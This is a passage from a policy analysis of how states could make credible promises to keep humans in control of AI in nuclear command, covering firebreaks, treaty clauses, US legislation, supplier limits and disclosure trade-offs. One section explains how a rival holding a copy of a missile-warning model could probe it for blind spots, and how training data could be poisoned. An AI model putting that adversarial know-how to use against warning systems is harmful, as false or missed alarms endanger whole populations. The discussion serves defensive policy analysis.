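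The last condition is included because software changes faster than governments review it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends periodic fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own systems for ways they could cause mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also warns that reviewers can no longer assume systems behave largely as designed. If a supplier updates a model every month and the state reviews it every five years, reviewers will examine one of every 60 versions.

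### Firebreaks in the machinery

Engineers could build some of these conditions into the command system. Kimball describes "tripwires" and "firebreaks", automated barriers that block any step towards nuclear use or escalation until a human approves it. He would keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI from choosing the targets in nuclear war plans. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up a menu of such measures. The partners plan to assess them for American forces, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the measures would work there.

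A physical gap between networks is a better signal than a block written in software, because it is harder to undo. Connecting the networks would require new equipment and tests, and more people would know about it. The gap also slows the state down, because a person has to carry the warning across it.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed by purpose. Authentication ensures that forces obey only genuine orders, and containment limits how much of the force one compromised post can reach. Leaders readily accept both because these safeguards protect their own control. They often resist safeguards that check the order itself, such as a rule that more than one person must agree to commit the force. A rival would therefore learn little from a promise of secure launch codes, which nearly any government would want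 anyway. It would learn more from a promise that a second person must confirm the launch order.

No firebreak protects a leader from bad information. If someone carries a false alarm across the gap on paper and the leader believes it, every barrier will open as designed.

### Two model clauses

A narrow clause might read:

> No nuclear weapon will be launched unless an authorised person deliberately orders that launch. No machine will treat silence, lost communications or the passing of time as an order.

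A broad clause might add:

> The state will keep one source of warning that uses no model trained on data, and an officer will assess every warning. No software will rank or recommend nuclear strikes. The leader may reject an assessment, and will have at least five minutes to consider it before ordering a launch. No uncrewed vehicle that can patrol or wait will carry a nuclear weapon. An independent team will review every software change before use.

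The table applies each clause to the same three cases.

| Case | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI filter that discards false missile tracks | Permitted, even as the only source of warning | Permitted if another source works without AI and reviewers have tested the filter |
| AI that ranks strike options | Permitted | Breach |
| Uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon | Unclear | Breach |

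The broad clause requires an officer to assess every warning, but it doesn't cover tracks that the warning filter discards, because these never reach the officer as warnings. Suppose the sensors produce 1,000 false tracks a year and the filter removes 950 of them. This saves officers a great deal of time, but nobody sees whether the filter also discarded a real missile's track. The drafters could fix this by requiring the system to keep discarded tracks on a second screen, where another officer can check them.

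A ranking is easy to disguise as a neutral list. If a program lists three prepared strikes in order of expected civilian deaths, it doesn't recommend any of them, but a leader in a hurry may well pick the first. The broad clause counts such a list as a ranking. A state that wanted to show the estimates could comply by listing the strikes in an order that planners had fixed beforehand.

Uncrewed vehicles are a problem for both texts. Under the narrow clause, a person might order a nuclear-armed underwater drone to sea, and software might choose its target three weeks later. The state could argue that it had complied because the launch happened when the drone left port. Requiring the order to name the target, and barring software from changing it, would close this gap.

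The broad clause uses the words "patrol or wait" to distinguish such drones from missiles, which are also uncrewed. But a state could build an uncrewed bomber, call it conventional and fit it with nuclear weapons later. Su and colleagues therefore suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems might have to cover every platform able to carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Militaries that want uncrewed conventional bombers would resist that.

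No autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation yet, so this is a good time for a ban. Depp and Scharre called in War on the Rocks for agreements on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Russia would be the hardest to persuade because it is developing the Poseidon torpedo. If Poseidon can patrol or wait, Moscow would have to give it up, while other states might give up only the option of building such a weapon.

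### Does a simple rule create an illusion of safety?

Saltini and Pan argue that pledges to keep a human in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the chance of an accidental launch below a set limit, and they suggest one in ten million a year. They base this approach on nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Engineers can choose how to meet such a benchmark, just as a regulator might require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a ripcord.

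To check a command system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of how one fault can lead to others. Suppose an AI produces false threat data once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, officers who check the original readings miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the false warning orders a strike one time in 100. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of one in 100 million, well within the limit. If the officers instead see only a summary by the same AI and miss the error half the time, the risk rises fiftyfold to one in two million. That is five times the limit, even though a human is in the loop in both cases.

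The criticism is therefore correct about safety. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) adds that autonomous conventional weapons and decision-support software can also lead to nuclear escalation, and that existing efforts to reduce the risks of military AI do not adequately address this.

But a probability makes a poor promise between rivals, because nobody can observe it directly. Eighty years without an accidental launch are compatible with an annual risk of almost 4 per cent, so experience cannot confirm a figure as small as one in ten million. The state's own engineers would have to produce the estimate, using inputs that a rival could not check. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures badly, that reactor regulators have kept some fixed rules for this reason, and that confident estimates for nuclear command may prove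 impossible.

Violations of a simple rule are easier to recognize and prove than violations of a numerical risk limit. Shanahan considers the automation of launch authority one of the gravest risks but also "relatively easy to proscribe". An officer who finds a circuit that can launch a missile without a human command knows that it is forbidden. A defector or a leaked document could prove publicly that the circuit exists, but no single document would prove that a risk was one in two million.

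A state's engineers can estimate risks privately to find out which safeguards matter most, and its diplomats can then promise those safeguards as plain rules. In the event tree above, almost all of the difference comes from whether officers can check the original readings. A government that wanted to add only one condition to the narrow clause could require a warning source that does not depend on AI.

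## Backing the promise with law, money and force posture

A government can easily withdraw a promise about human control unless it has tied the promise to something slower or more painful to undo. The table compares the main ways to do this, using the four cost mechanisms (sunk, instalment, reducible and tied-hands).

| Act | Main cost mechanism | Who can see it | Time to undo | Price in security |
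|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Tied hands, weakly | Anyone, if published | A day | Almost none |
| Statute | Tied hands | Anyone can read it; few can check compliance | Months or years in the United States, weeks in some states | Less freedom in a crisis |
| Analysts and sensors that work without AI | Instalments | Readers of budgets, in part | Fast to close, slow to rebuild | Money and some speed |
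| Giving up a type of weapon | Sunk, if the state destroys it | Satellites, for large systems | Years | Whatever the weapon was for |
| Leaving launch on warning | Reducible, if the state first pays for forces that can survive an attack | Satellites, if it changes hardware | Days to months | More exposed silos |
| Limits on behaviour | Tied hands | The rival's own crews | At once | Less intelligence about the rival |
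| Limits set by an AI supplier | Tied hands, through a company | Few outsiders | As long as it takes to change supplier | Losing a tool at a bad moment |

### What American law requires

Congress first legislated on AI in nuclear command in December 2024, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section is the source of the phrase "positive human actions", but it has little legal force. Its heading describes it as a "sense of Congress", the usual label for a non-binding opinion. The stronger half is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). A ban would have used "shall not" or cut off funding. Congress attached no penalty, definition or reporting duty, and in the other half it spoke well of AI for early-warning networks and planning.

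The section on AI in nuclear weapons in the FY2025 NDAA constrains the government only a little, by giving critics a sentence to quote if an administration automates a launch decision. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, gives it too much credit in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by saying that it keeps the final authorisation firmly under human control.

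The Biden administration had issued a stricter rule two months earlier. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the rule forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions, and allowed no waivers. It therefore covered warning and advice, which section 1638 leaves open. But a president can replace an executive rule with another. Small Wars Journal reported that in June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A foreign planner should therefore not expect such rules to outlast a president who opposes them.

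The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2023, would have had more force. It would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", and written the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop into law (Executive Gov, 2023). A spending ban is enforceable because American officials who knowingly violate it can face prosecution. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

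Guerra argued in *Modernizing Arms Control* (2024) that passing the bill would itself reassure China. Beijing had made talks on nuclear stability conditional on American concessions over Taiwan, and Washington could change its own law without making any. That is a sensible use of a statute, though Guerra also thought it insufficient without safety research and direct measures with China. A ban on something Washington had no plan to do would have required it to give up little, so China would have learned little about American plans to use AI for warning and advice.

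Senators revived the idea in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's rule on other autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a ban in its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. That ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

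The two verbs cover different systems. A computer that chose when to fire would violate the committee's text. Software that encoded and sent an order the president had already given would be allowed under that text, but might count as "execution" under Slotkin's. Neither version restricts software that filters warnings or ranks strike options. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting a week before the committee finished its draft, but the committee left the ban out.

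NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Slotkin told reporters that inclusion in the base text meant both parties agreed. The committee approved the whole draft 18 to 9. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the House and Senate. The June ban has no legal force unless that text includes it and the president signs the bill.

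The fiscal 2026 act made a nuclear rule unrelated to AI more durable. Every year since fiscal 2017, Congress had forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. In December 2025 it moved this minimum into the permanent legal code, together with a floor of 450 launch facilities, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The rule now stays in force unless Congress passes a new law to remove it. A requirement for human control in the same code would be equally hard to drop. The act also set up a Pentagon committee to plan for advanced AI, whose duties include proposing guardrails, but its proposals are not binding.

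### Why a statute means more in some capitals than in others

A law is a useful signal when a leader who wants to break it cannot easily change it. An American president would need majorities in both chambers of Congress to repeal a ban on automated launch, and the debate would give rivals months of warning. Russian and Chinese leaders can change laws more easily. In October 2023 Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia could withdraw its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and he signed the law doing so four weeks later. In 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. Rivals could learn from a Russian or Chinese law on nuclear AI what the leadership wanted at the time, much as they could from a speech, but they would learn little about what it could do later.

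Statutes can also make insiders more likely to report violations. Suppose 20 officials know about a forbidden launch program. If it violates only a policy, each might have a 1 per cent chance of reporting it to someone who will make it public, so the chance of exposure is 18 per cent. If it violates a law and each official's chance of reporting it rises to 3 per cent, the chance of exposure is 46 per cent. In the earlier example, lying was no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeded 25 per cent. The effect depends on courts, legislators or journalists who can act on a report. Where they cannot, the state's own officers may still follow the law, but rivals have less reason to rely on it.

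American law is less binding than this suggests, because the executive interprets it. In their review of war powers, Patell and Guest note that the constitution requires Congress to approve a war, yet one administration held that its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", and another that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. One proposed reform covered only combat expected to last more than a week, so it would not have applied to a quick first strike. Government lawyers would have at least as much room to interpret "meaningful human control". A statute that required an authorised person to enter a command for every launch would leave them less room.

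### Limits set by AI suppliers

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can write limits into the contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. The dispute was not about nuclear launch and is relevant to it mainly through Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) presents the Senate draft, which includes the nuclear-launch ban, as a response to the dispute.

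A supplier's limit would be a weak signal even without such pressure. Rivals seldom see the contract, and a government can change suppliers or run a model whose weights are public. Foreign observers may also doubt that the company is independent. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the Go program from Google's DeepMind as an extension of American state power.

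The "any lawful use" policy makes statutes more important. If suppliers cannot forbid any use that the law permits, a legal ban on AI launch decisions is the only outside limit left. Su and colleagues suggest that regulators also set higher standards for AI that may enter nuclear systems and place duties on its suppliers, as the European Union's AI Act does for risky civilian uses. The state making the promise would then set the limit itself, and a rival could at least read it.

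### Paying for people and tests

Spending is a poor signal when the amount is small for the state. Suppose a state employs 200 analysts to assess warnings by hand, at $150,000 each per year. That would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.003 per cent of the $901 billion that the US Congress authorised for defence in fiscal 2026. A state that meant to cheat could easily afford it. Rivals would learn more from seeing the analysts stay in their jobs than from the amount spent.

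A rival also learns little from spending that the state would have done anyway. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting AI models to follow written rules, which developers and governments want for their own reasons. It applies equally to nuclear software, since every government wants its warning system to be reliable. Building a second sensor network without machine learning when the first already worked well would be more convincing, because the state would have fewer other reasons to do it.

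Budget cuts also send signals. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for showing that autonomous systems work as expected against opponents who adapt, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office by two-thirds. A rival comparing the two documents would have reason to trust the budget request more than the draft.

### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

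Su and colleagues propose, as a near-term goal, a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, perhaps extended to every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Accepting the ban would reveal little about states that have nothing to scrap. It would reveal more about Russia, which would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Putin unveiled in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. Russia said it had tested the torpedo under nuclear power in October 2025, and wants 30 of them, according to an article cited by Su and colleagues. Whether Poseidon is autonomous depends on how Russia uses it. If an officer chooses a target city and the torpedo follows a fixed course, it resembles a very slow ballistic missile. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would need 50 hours to cover 5,000 kilometres, and Russia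 would be relying on its software for that whole time, even with a human in the loop at launch. The war could end before it arrived, and an order to turn back might not reach it because radio signals barely penetrate seawater.

Poseidon is easier to monitor than software. It needs specially built submarines, which satellites can photograph in port. Scrapping them would be a sunk cost and take years to reverse. Moscow would presumably want something in return, perhaps limits on missile defence. Exempting Poseidon would remove the main sacrifice the ban requires. A compromise would let Russia keep Poseidon but bar the weapon from waiting at sea or choosing its own target. Moscow would give up less, but other states would find compliance much harder to verify.

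The new US B-21 bomber will carry nuclear and conventional weapons, and the Air Force designed it to allow for flight without a crew. A ban on every uncrewed platform able to carry nuclear weapons would rule out flying it without a crew, even on conventional missions. The United States could instead leave the nuclear wiring out of any uncrewed version, but that would probably not be enough by itself. When the United States removed nuclear equipment from some B-52 bombers under New START, Russia complained that the change was reversible.

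### Leaving launch on warning

Giving up launch on warning would remove the main reason to use software to speed up warning and advice. Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt counterattack and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The software would still be useful, for example for alerting leaders to take shelter, but a false alarm would no longer force them to decide whether to launch.

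A change in posture can also be slow to reverse if it involves hardware. Suppose a state takes the warheads off 400 missiles and has ten crews, each able to refit one missile a day. Restoring the whole force would take 40 days, and satellites might detect the warhead convoys. If the state changes only its plans and leaves the missiles ready, the change is about as easy to reverse as a change to code. Even the hardware change carries the risk Podvig saw in visible changes of readiness during a crisis.

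The standard objection to giving up launch on warning is that a state with most of its warheads in silos could lose too many in a first strike to deter its enemy. Suppose state A has 400 warheads in silos and 800 on submarines at sea, while state B has 300 in silos and 50 elsewhere. If an attack on either state destroys nine-tenths of its silo warheads and none of the others, A still has 840 of its 1,200 warheads, but B has only 80 of its 350. If B believes it needs 100 for deterrence, it would have to buy mobile launchers or submarines before giving up launch on warning, and better sensors may make those easier to find.

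The objection is much weaker for state A, which resembles the United States. American silos also have some value even if nobody launches from them early. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of the 450 launch facilities would use 900, well over half of the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia to deploy. Such an attack would make little sense, because the United States would still have hundreds of warheads at sea. The threat of early launch could make it even less attractive, but the extra deterrence is probably small and comes with the risk of launching on a false alarm.

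Su and colleagues find that states seem to hold to launch on warning more firmly than before. Some analysts think India is acquiring the option too, because it stores some missiles in sealed canisters that allow it to fit warheads in advance. In the United States, past defence acts set a minimum of 400 intercontinental missiles and forbade spending to lower their alert level. A president who wanted to send this signal might therefore need Congress to change the law first, which would make the signal slower but more believable.

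### The reciprocal cuts of 1991 and 1992

The largest precedent for restraint without a treaty is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, a series of parallel announcements at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. He also removed tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields and naval combat, from surface ships and attack submarines, and took bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert.

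Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev responded by pledging that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, take its own tactical weapons off ships, and stand down 503 intercontinental missiles. In January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin added that Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical warheads, half of its nuclear anti-aircraft warheads and half of its air-launched tactical warheads. By contrast, the two countries had needed nine years to negotiate the START treaty, which included extensive inspections.

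Although the initiatives had almost no verification, the cuts were large. Both governments had selfish reasons to make them. Washington feared losing track of Soviet warheads as the country broke up, and its own nuclear artillery had lost most of its purpose once Soviet troops began to leave central Europe. Moscow also wanted the weapons out of the outlying republics. With his announcement, Bush signaled to Gorbachev that the United States would not exploit the withdrawal, which made it easier for both governments to do what they already wanted.

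In 2004 a senior American official said there was concern that Russia had not fully kept its pledges, and the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among commitments Russia was violating. Moscow insisted it had honoured them. Neither side could settle the dispute, partly because Russia had never published how many weapons it started with. If a state promises to destroy half of an arsenal that rivals estimate at 3,000 to 4,000 weapons, it can keep anywhere from 1,500 to 2,000 and claim it kept its promise.

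A government could open a similar exchange over nuclear AI by taking the first step and inviting its rival to match it within weeks. The precedent suggests choosing steps that a rival can count against a published baseline. For example, a government could declare that it has 12 warning centres staffed by officers and promise to keep all 12. A promise to "limit automation" would give the rival nothing to count. Even with countable steps, the exchange would work best for functions neither side much wants. Russia and the United States could probably exchange promises about automated launch this way, but not about software that filters missile tracks.

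### Rules for behaviour near nuclear forces

States that will not limit the size or makeup of their forces may still limit how they use them. In 1972, after years of their ships harassing and sometimes colliding with each other, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It did not limit the number or type of ships, but it forbade mock attacks on the other side's ships, required vessels shadowing a fleet to keep a safe distance, and set up yearly meetings where naval officers reviewed complaints. A second agreement, in 1989, covered a wider range of dangerous activities, including interference with command and control networks.

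Su and colleagues suggest applying this model to AI. The rules might cover strikes like those of 2024 and 2025, when AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. In May 2025 an Indian missile with AI-based guidance also hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. India and Pakistan could agree not to send AI-guided weapons within a set distance of such centres, and the United States and Russia could promise not to let autonomous vehicles or software agents probe each other's warning networks.

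Such rules are easy to break, but violations outdoors are also easy to detect. A state can see a drone enter its forbidden zone, so the chance of exposure may be 80 or 90 per cent even without inspections. Cyber intrusions are harder to attribute. The rules may also fail in wartime, when they are most needed, because a state at war has strong reasons to blind its enemy. Ukraine would hardly have accepted limits on hitting bombers that were attacking its cities.

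Agreements to keep forces apart are harder to apply to submarines. Australia, Britain and the United States planned to test AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese firm has proposed a network of underwater detectors. The 1972 agreement covers ships and aircraft, whose crews can see each other. A rule to stay 50 kilometres away from a hidden submarine would require its owner to reveal its location. States could instead agree on areas that uncrewed submarine-hunting vehicles must not enter, but each would have to believe that the other kept submarines there only for deterrence.

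### Options from research on powerful AI

Patell and Guest, who work at the AI policy research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give the most developed list of further measures. They write about powerful AI in general, where the temptation to cheat is far greater than with a promise about launch software.

Several of their measures would carry over fairly easily to nuclear forces. A government could appoint commanders with a record of restraint. It could write limits into a model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave, and publish the procedure for changing it. It could also open its most secret weapons programmes to more legislators. The US defence secretary can currently restrict some information about these programmes to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. Requiring the government to tell the full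 defence committees about any AI added to the nuclear launch chain would let more people expose a breach.

Patell and Guest point out that new oversight rules for secret AI weapons may lead rivals to suspect that such weapons are on the way. A sudden law on AI in nuclear command could raise the same suspicion, which is a reason to announce it as part of an existing policy.

Other measures, called foreclosure guarantees, aim to make a forbidden act impossible. One is the "active shield", a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to aggression. For nuclear weapons this would create a new difficulty, because a sensor and a program would have to determine what counts as aggression. The president would still have to order the launch, but the software could block it, and if it missed an attack, the state would be unable to use its weapons. The locks already fitted to nuclear weapons are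 a more modest precedent. They stop an individual from using a weapon without authority, but not the government that holds the codes.

They also examine escrow, a deposit that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, the state can wait until then and cheat. To avoid this, the United States could house AI chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them after a breach. The deposit must also be large enough to matter, and a powerful state might take it back by force. A state could sensibly keep chips for civilian research in another country, but not chips that run a nuclear warning system.

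Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough and recommend combining several. The earlier example shows why this can work. A false promise was worth 10 and the penalty for exposure was 40, so at a 20 per cent chance of exposure a cheat expected to lose only 8. If a statute and a public commitment to allies added 15 to the penalty, the expected loss would rise to 11, more than the false promise was worth. Patell and Guest add that rivals are usually unsure what a state can do and what it wants, so a measure that shifts their estimate part of the way may be enough to stop them from taking drastic steps.

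## Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

A state that has made sacrifices to back its promise must still show rivals some evidence that it is keeping its word, and that evidence may also help them attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Warning systems are especially hard to open to inspection, because an enemy who learns how a system recognises missiles also learns how to deceive it.

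### A floor and a ceiling on openness

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One may secretly build a forbidden weapon, and the other can respond by building weapons of its own or going to war. Both would do better under a deal in which the first state abstains and the second rewards it with better terms. The first state will keep to the deal only if it would not gain by cheating.

Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the rival detects an effort that is still under way, G the gain from success, k the cost of trying, and S what the cheat forfeits when the deal collapses. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state complies if

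(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from being found out. It counts successful efforts as found out because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to bargain with it. If λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, for example, the right side is 9, and the state complies once τ reaches about 39 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises if cheating succeeds faster, reaching about 65 per cent at λ = 0.15. The minimum for nuclear AI is probably high, because software is quick to install and a state that secretly automated its launch advice would have no reason to reveal it.

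If the rival's satellites and spies already collect enough information to verify the deal, the first state need not disclose anything. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked this way, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. Otherwise the state has to disclose information, which may also help the rival in a war. Beyond some point, the rival gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that disclosure stay below that point.

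Suppose the deal is worth 50 to the rival, and conflict is worth 20 to it when it has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a cheat. If each further ten points of detection adds 5 to the value of conflict, the ceiling is 70 per cent, which leaves room for a deal. If each adds 15, the ceiling is 30 per cent, which is below either floor, so no level of openness would satisfy both states.

Iraq is the clearest case of a state that could not safely disclose enough to reassure its adversary. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Those inspections could have helped the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein, because the office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Similarly, a government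 that refuses to show its warning software may be hiding only the software's weaknesses.

States can sometimes secure more disclosure by proposing less intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed inspections at a single missile plant, which would miss some violations but expose far fewer secrets. Meanwhile, after Gorbachev took power, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1987. This Soviet shift fits the argument of Vaynman's later book, summarised in the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible.

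Nuclear warning software is close to the worst case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria, though they do not discuss AI. The software is small and quick to change, and it runs in military buildings that hold many other secrets.

### What an enemy could do with a warning model

Suppose a state gives its rival a copy of the model that distinguishes missile launches from other sources of heat. The rival's engineers can feed the copy a simulated launch, adjust the brightness and length of the burn, and repeat this, a million times if necessary, until they find a launch the model fails to detect. Without the copy, they would have to fire real missiles and guess how the model had classified them. An outdated copy would help them too, since models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

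The training data would be almost as useful to an enemy. Gaps in it would reveal which missiles the model wasn't trained on, and the list of sources would show where to plant false examples, a technique called data poisoning. For *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) ran a tabletop exercise in which players advised the leader of a fictional country in a crisis. They often asked how they could be sure that nobody had poisoned their systems, and they worried most when they had to rely on a single system that merged several streams of data. A state that had disclosed its data sources would have more reason to doubt its own alarms, even if no one had tampered with the data.

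Someone could use the same knowledge to fake an attack. A state's main rival has little reason to do this, because it would be the target of any retaliation. But a third country or a terrorist group might want two nuclear powers to fight, so the state has to consider who else could obtain what it tells its rival.

### Seven disclosures, from safest to most dangerous

The table ranks seven things a state could disclose. The order is a judgement, and the harm a disclosure does can depend more on how carefully the state makes it than on where it ranks.

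| Disclosure | What it proves | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy and chain of responsibility | Officers have a rule to follow, and a named office answers for breaches | Very little, if it leaves out people and places |
| 2. Test standards | The state knows how such software fails and has set a bar | The conditions that the tests leave out |
| 3. List of functions without AI | Little by itself, but one leak could refute it | By omission, where the state does use AI |
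| 4. Summary of a fail-safe review | Someone has looked for dangerous faults | The kinds of weakness found, including any that remain |
| 5. Incident reports | The state notices its errors and admits them | What confuses its systems |
| 6. Demonstrations | One version behaved as promised on one day | Speed, accuracy and working procedures |
| 7. Technical design | The most about what the software can do | A means of rehearsing deception |

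A state should first disclose which office approves AI for nuclear use, which office can suspend it, and to whom both report. A state could easily lie about this, but later evidence could expose the lie. For example, if a government has announced that a particular office must approve every change, a rival that discovers a contract bypassing that office would have reason to doubt the announcement.

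Test standards need more care. If a state publishes a rule that software must still work when a fifth of its sensors fail, an enemy could infer that knocking out two-fifths might break it. The state can publish the kinds of test it runs and keep the figures secret. Technical experts who took part in the study by Wehsener and colleagues thought states could agree on common standards without revealing sensitive methods. Players also saw a risk in helping a rival test properly, because the rival's software would improve. For early warning, that risk may be worth taking, since a false alarm in the rival's system endangers both countries.

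A list of functions that don't use AI can also reveal which ones do. If a state has twelve functions and lists eight as free of AI, its rival knows to look at the other four. The state could avoid this by naming only the functions closest to launch, such as creating launch orders, and stating that the list does not describe the rest of the system.

Incident reports become safer to publish as the equipment they describe goes out of use. Investigators later blamed the 1983 false alarm from Soviet early-warning satellites on sunlight reflected from high clouds. That explanation would have been valuable to an enemy in 1983, but it is harmless now because the satellites are long out of use. A state could at first tell its rival only that an error had occurred and was over, then publish the cause after replacing the equipment.

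A state that demonstrates its software to foreign visitors must decide who chooses the inputs. Visitors learn little if the host picks cases that the software handles well, but they can search for failures if they choose the cases themselves. It may be safer to demonstrate how personnel respond to the software's recommendations. Foreign officers could watch a drill, run on invented data, in which some of the recommendations are deliberately false.

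Few states would disclose the technical design to a rival, and they would be right not to. Some cryptographic methods, however, might let a rival confirm a fact about software without seeing the software.

Disclosures that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. A job advertisement might name a software supplier, a test standard might mention infrared data, and a budget might show that one of two radar programmes has closed. An enemy who combined these details could guess which sensor the AI model depends on. The state therefore needs one office to review everything the government releases on the subject, including documents from parts of the military where staff do not think of their work as nuclear.

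Different disclosures suit different audiences. States should announce their policies publicly, because allies and voters can object to a breach only if they know about the promise. If a rival's sensors may have detected an incident, the state should tell that rival first. India has a harder choice than most, since evidence that would reassure Pakistan might also help China. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving full access to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust that party to keep secrets, and the UN inspectors in Iraq could not keep American intelligence out of their work.

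### The 2023 list of confidence-building measures

The study by Wehsener and colleagues is also one of the fuller attempts to list practical steps on nuclear AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, produced it with sponsorship from the US State Department. The study's appendix describes 12 confidence-building measures in four groups and places each on a scale from less to more effort and international collaboration, without numerical scores.

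| Group | Measures | Example at the low end | Example at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or non-use of AI in weapons and military systems | 2 | An official says that the country would not build an AI "dead hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
| Trust, safety and responsible use | 4 | An official promises internal test standards for nuclear systems | States agree on standards and inspect one another |
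| Communication and crisis response | 3 | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | Three presidents confer on a shared hotline |
| Collaboration, education and transparency | 3 | Researchers from two allied countries talk informally | The UN sets up a working group of companies |

The scale is more useful as a list of options than as a ranking, because it measures how hard a step is rather than how much it would reassure anyone. A WhatsApp message sent five minutes after a false alarm could do more to reassure than a UN working group that meets for ten years. The scale also combines effort with collaboration, so it has no natural place for a step that is demanding but unilateral, such as keeping launch networks physically separate from warning software.

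Most examples at the low end of the scale are public statements by officials, which have little credibility unless something backs them. More promising measures in the middle of the scale include agreement on how to test nuclear software, exchanges of doctrine, shared definitions of AI applications, and a norm against poisoning data on which safety depends. That norm could work much like the rules for behaviour near nuclear forces. It would require no disclosure, though a state that found poisoned data would struggle to prove who had done it.

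Players in the exercise also suggested telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development. This would be reassuring if the systems were in a laboratory, but some of the same players wanted to leave them switched on during the crisis to measure their accuracy. A leader might see a trial system's output and act on it. A rival that is told a system is still in development should ask whether it is connected to live data and who can see its results.

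### Fail-safe reviews

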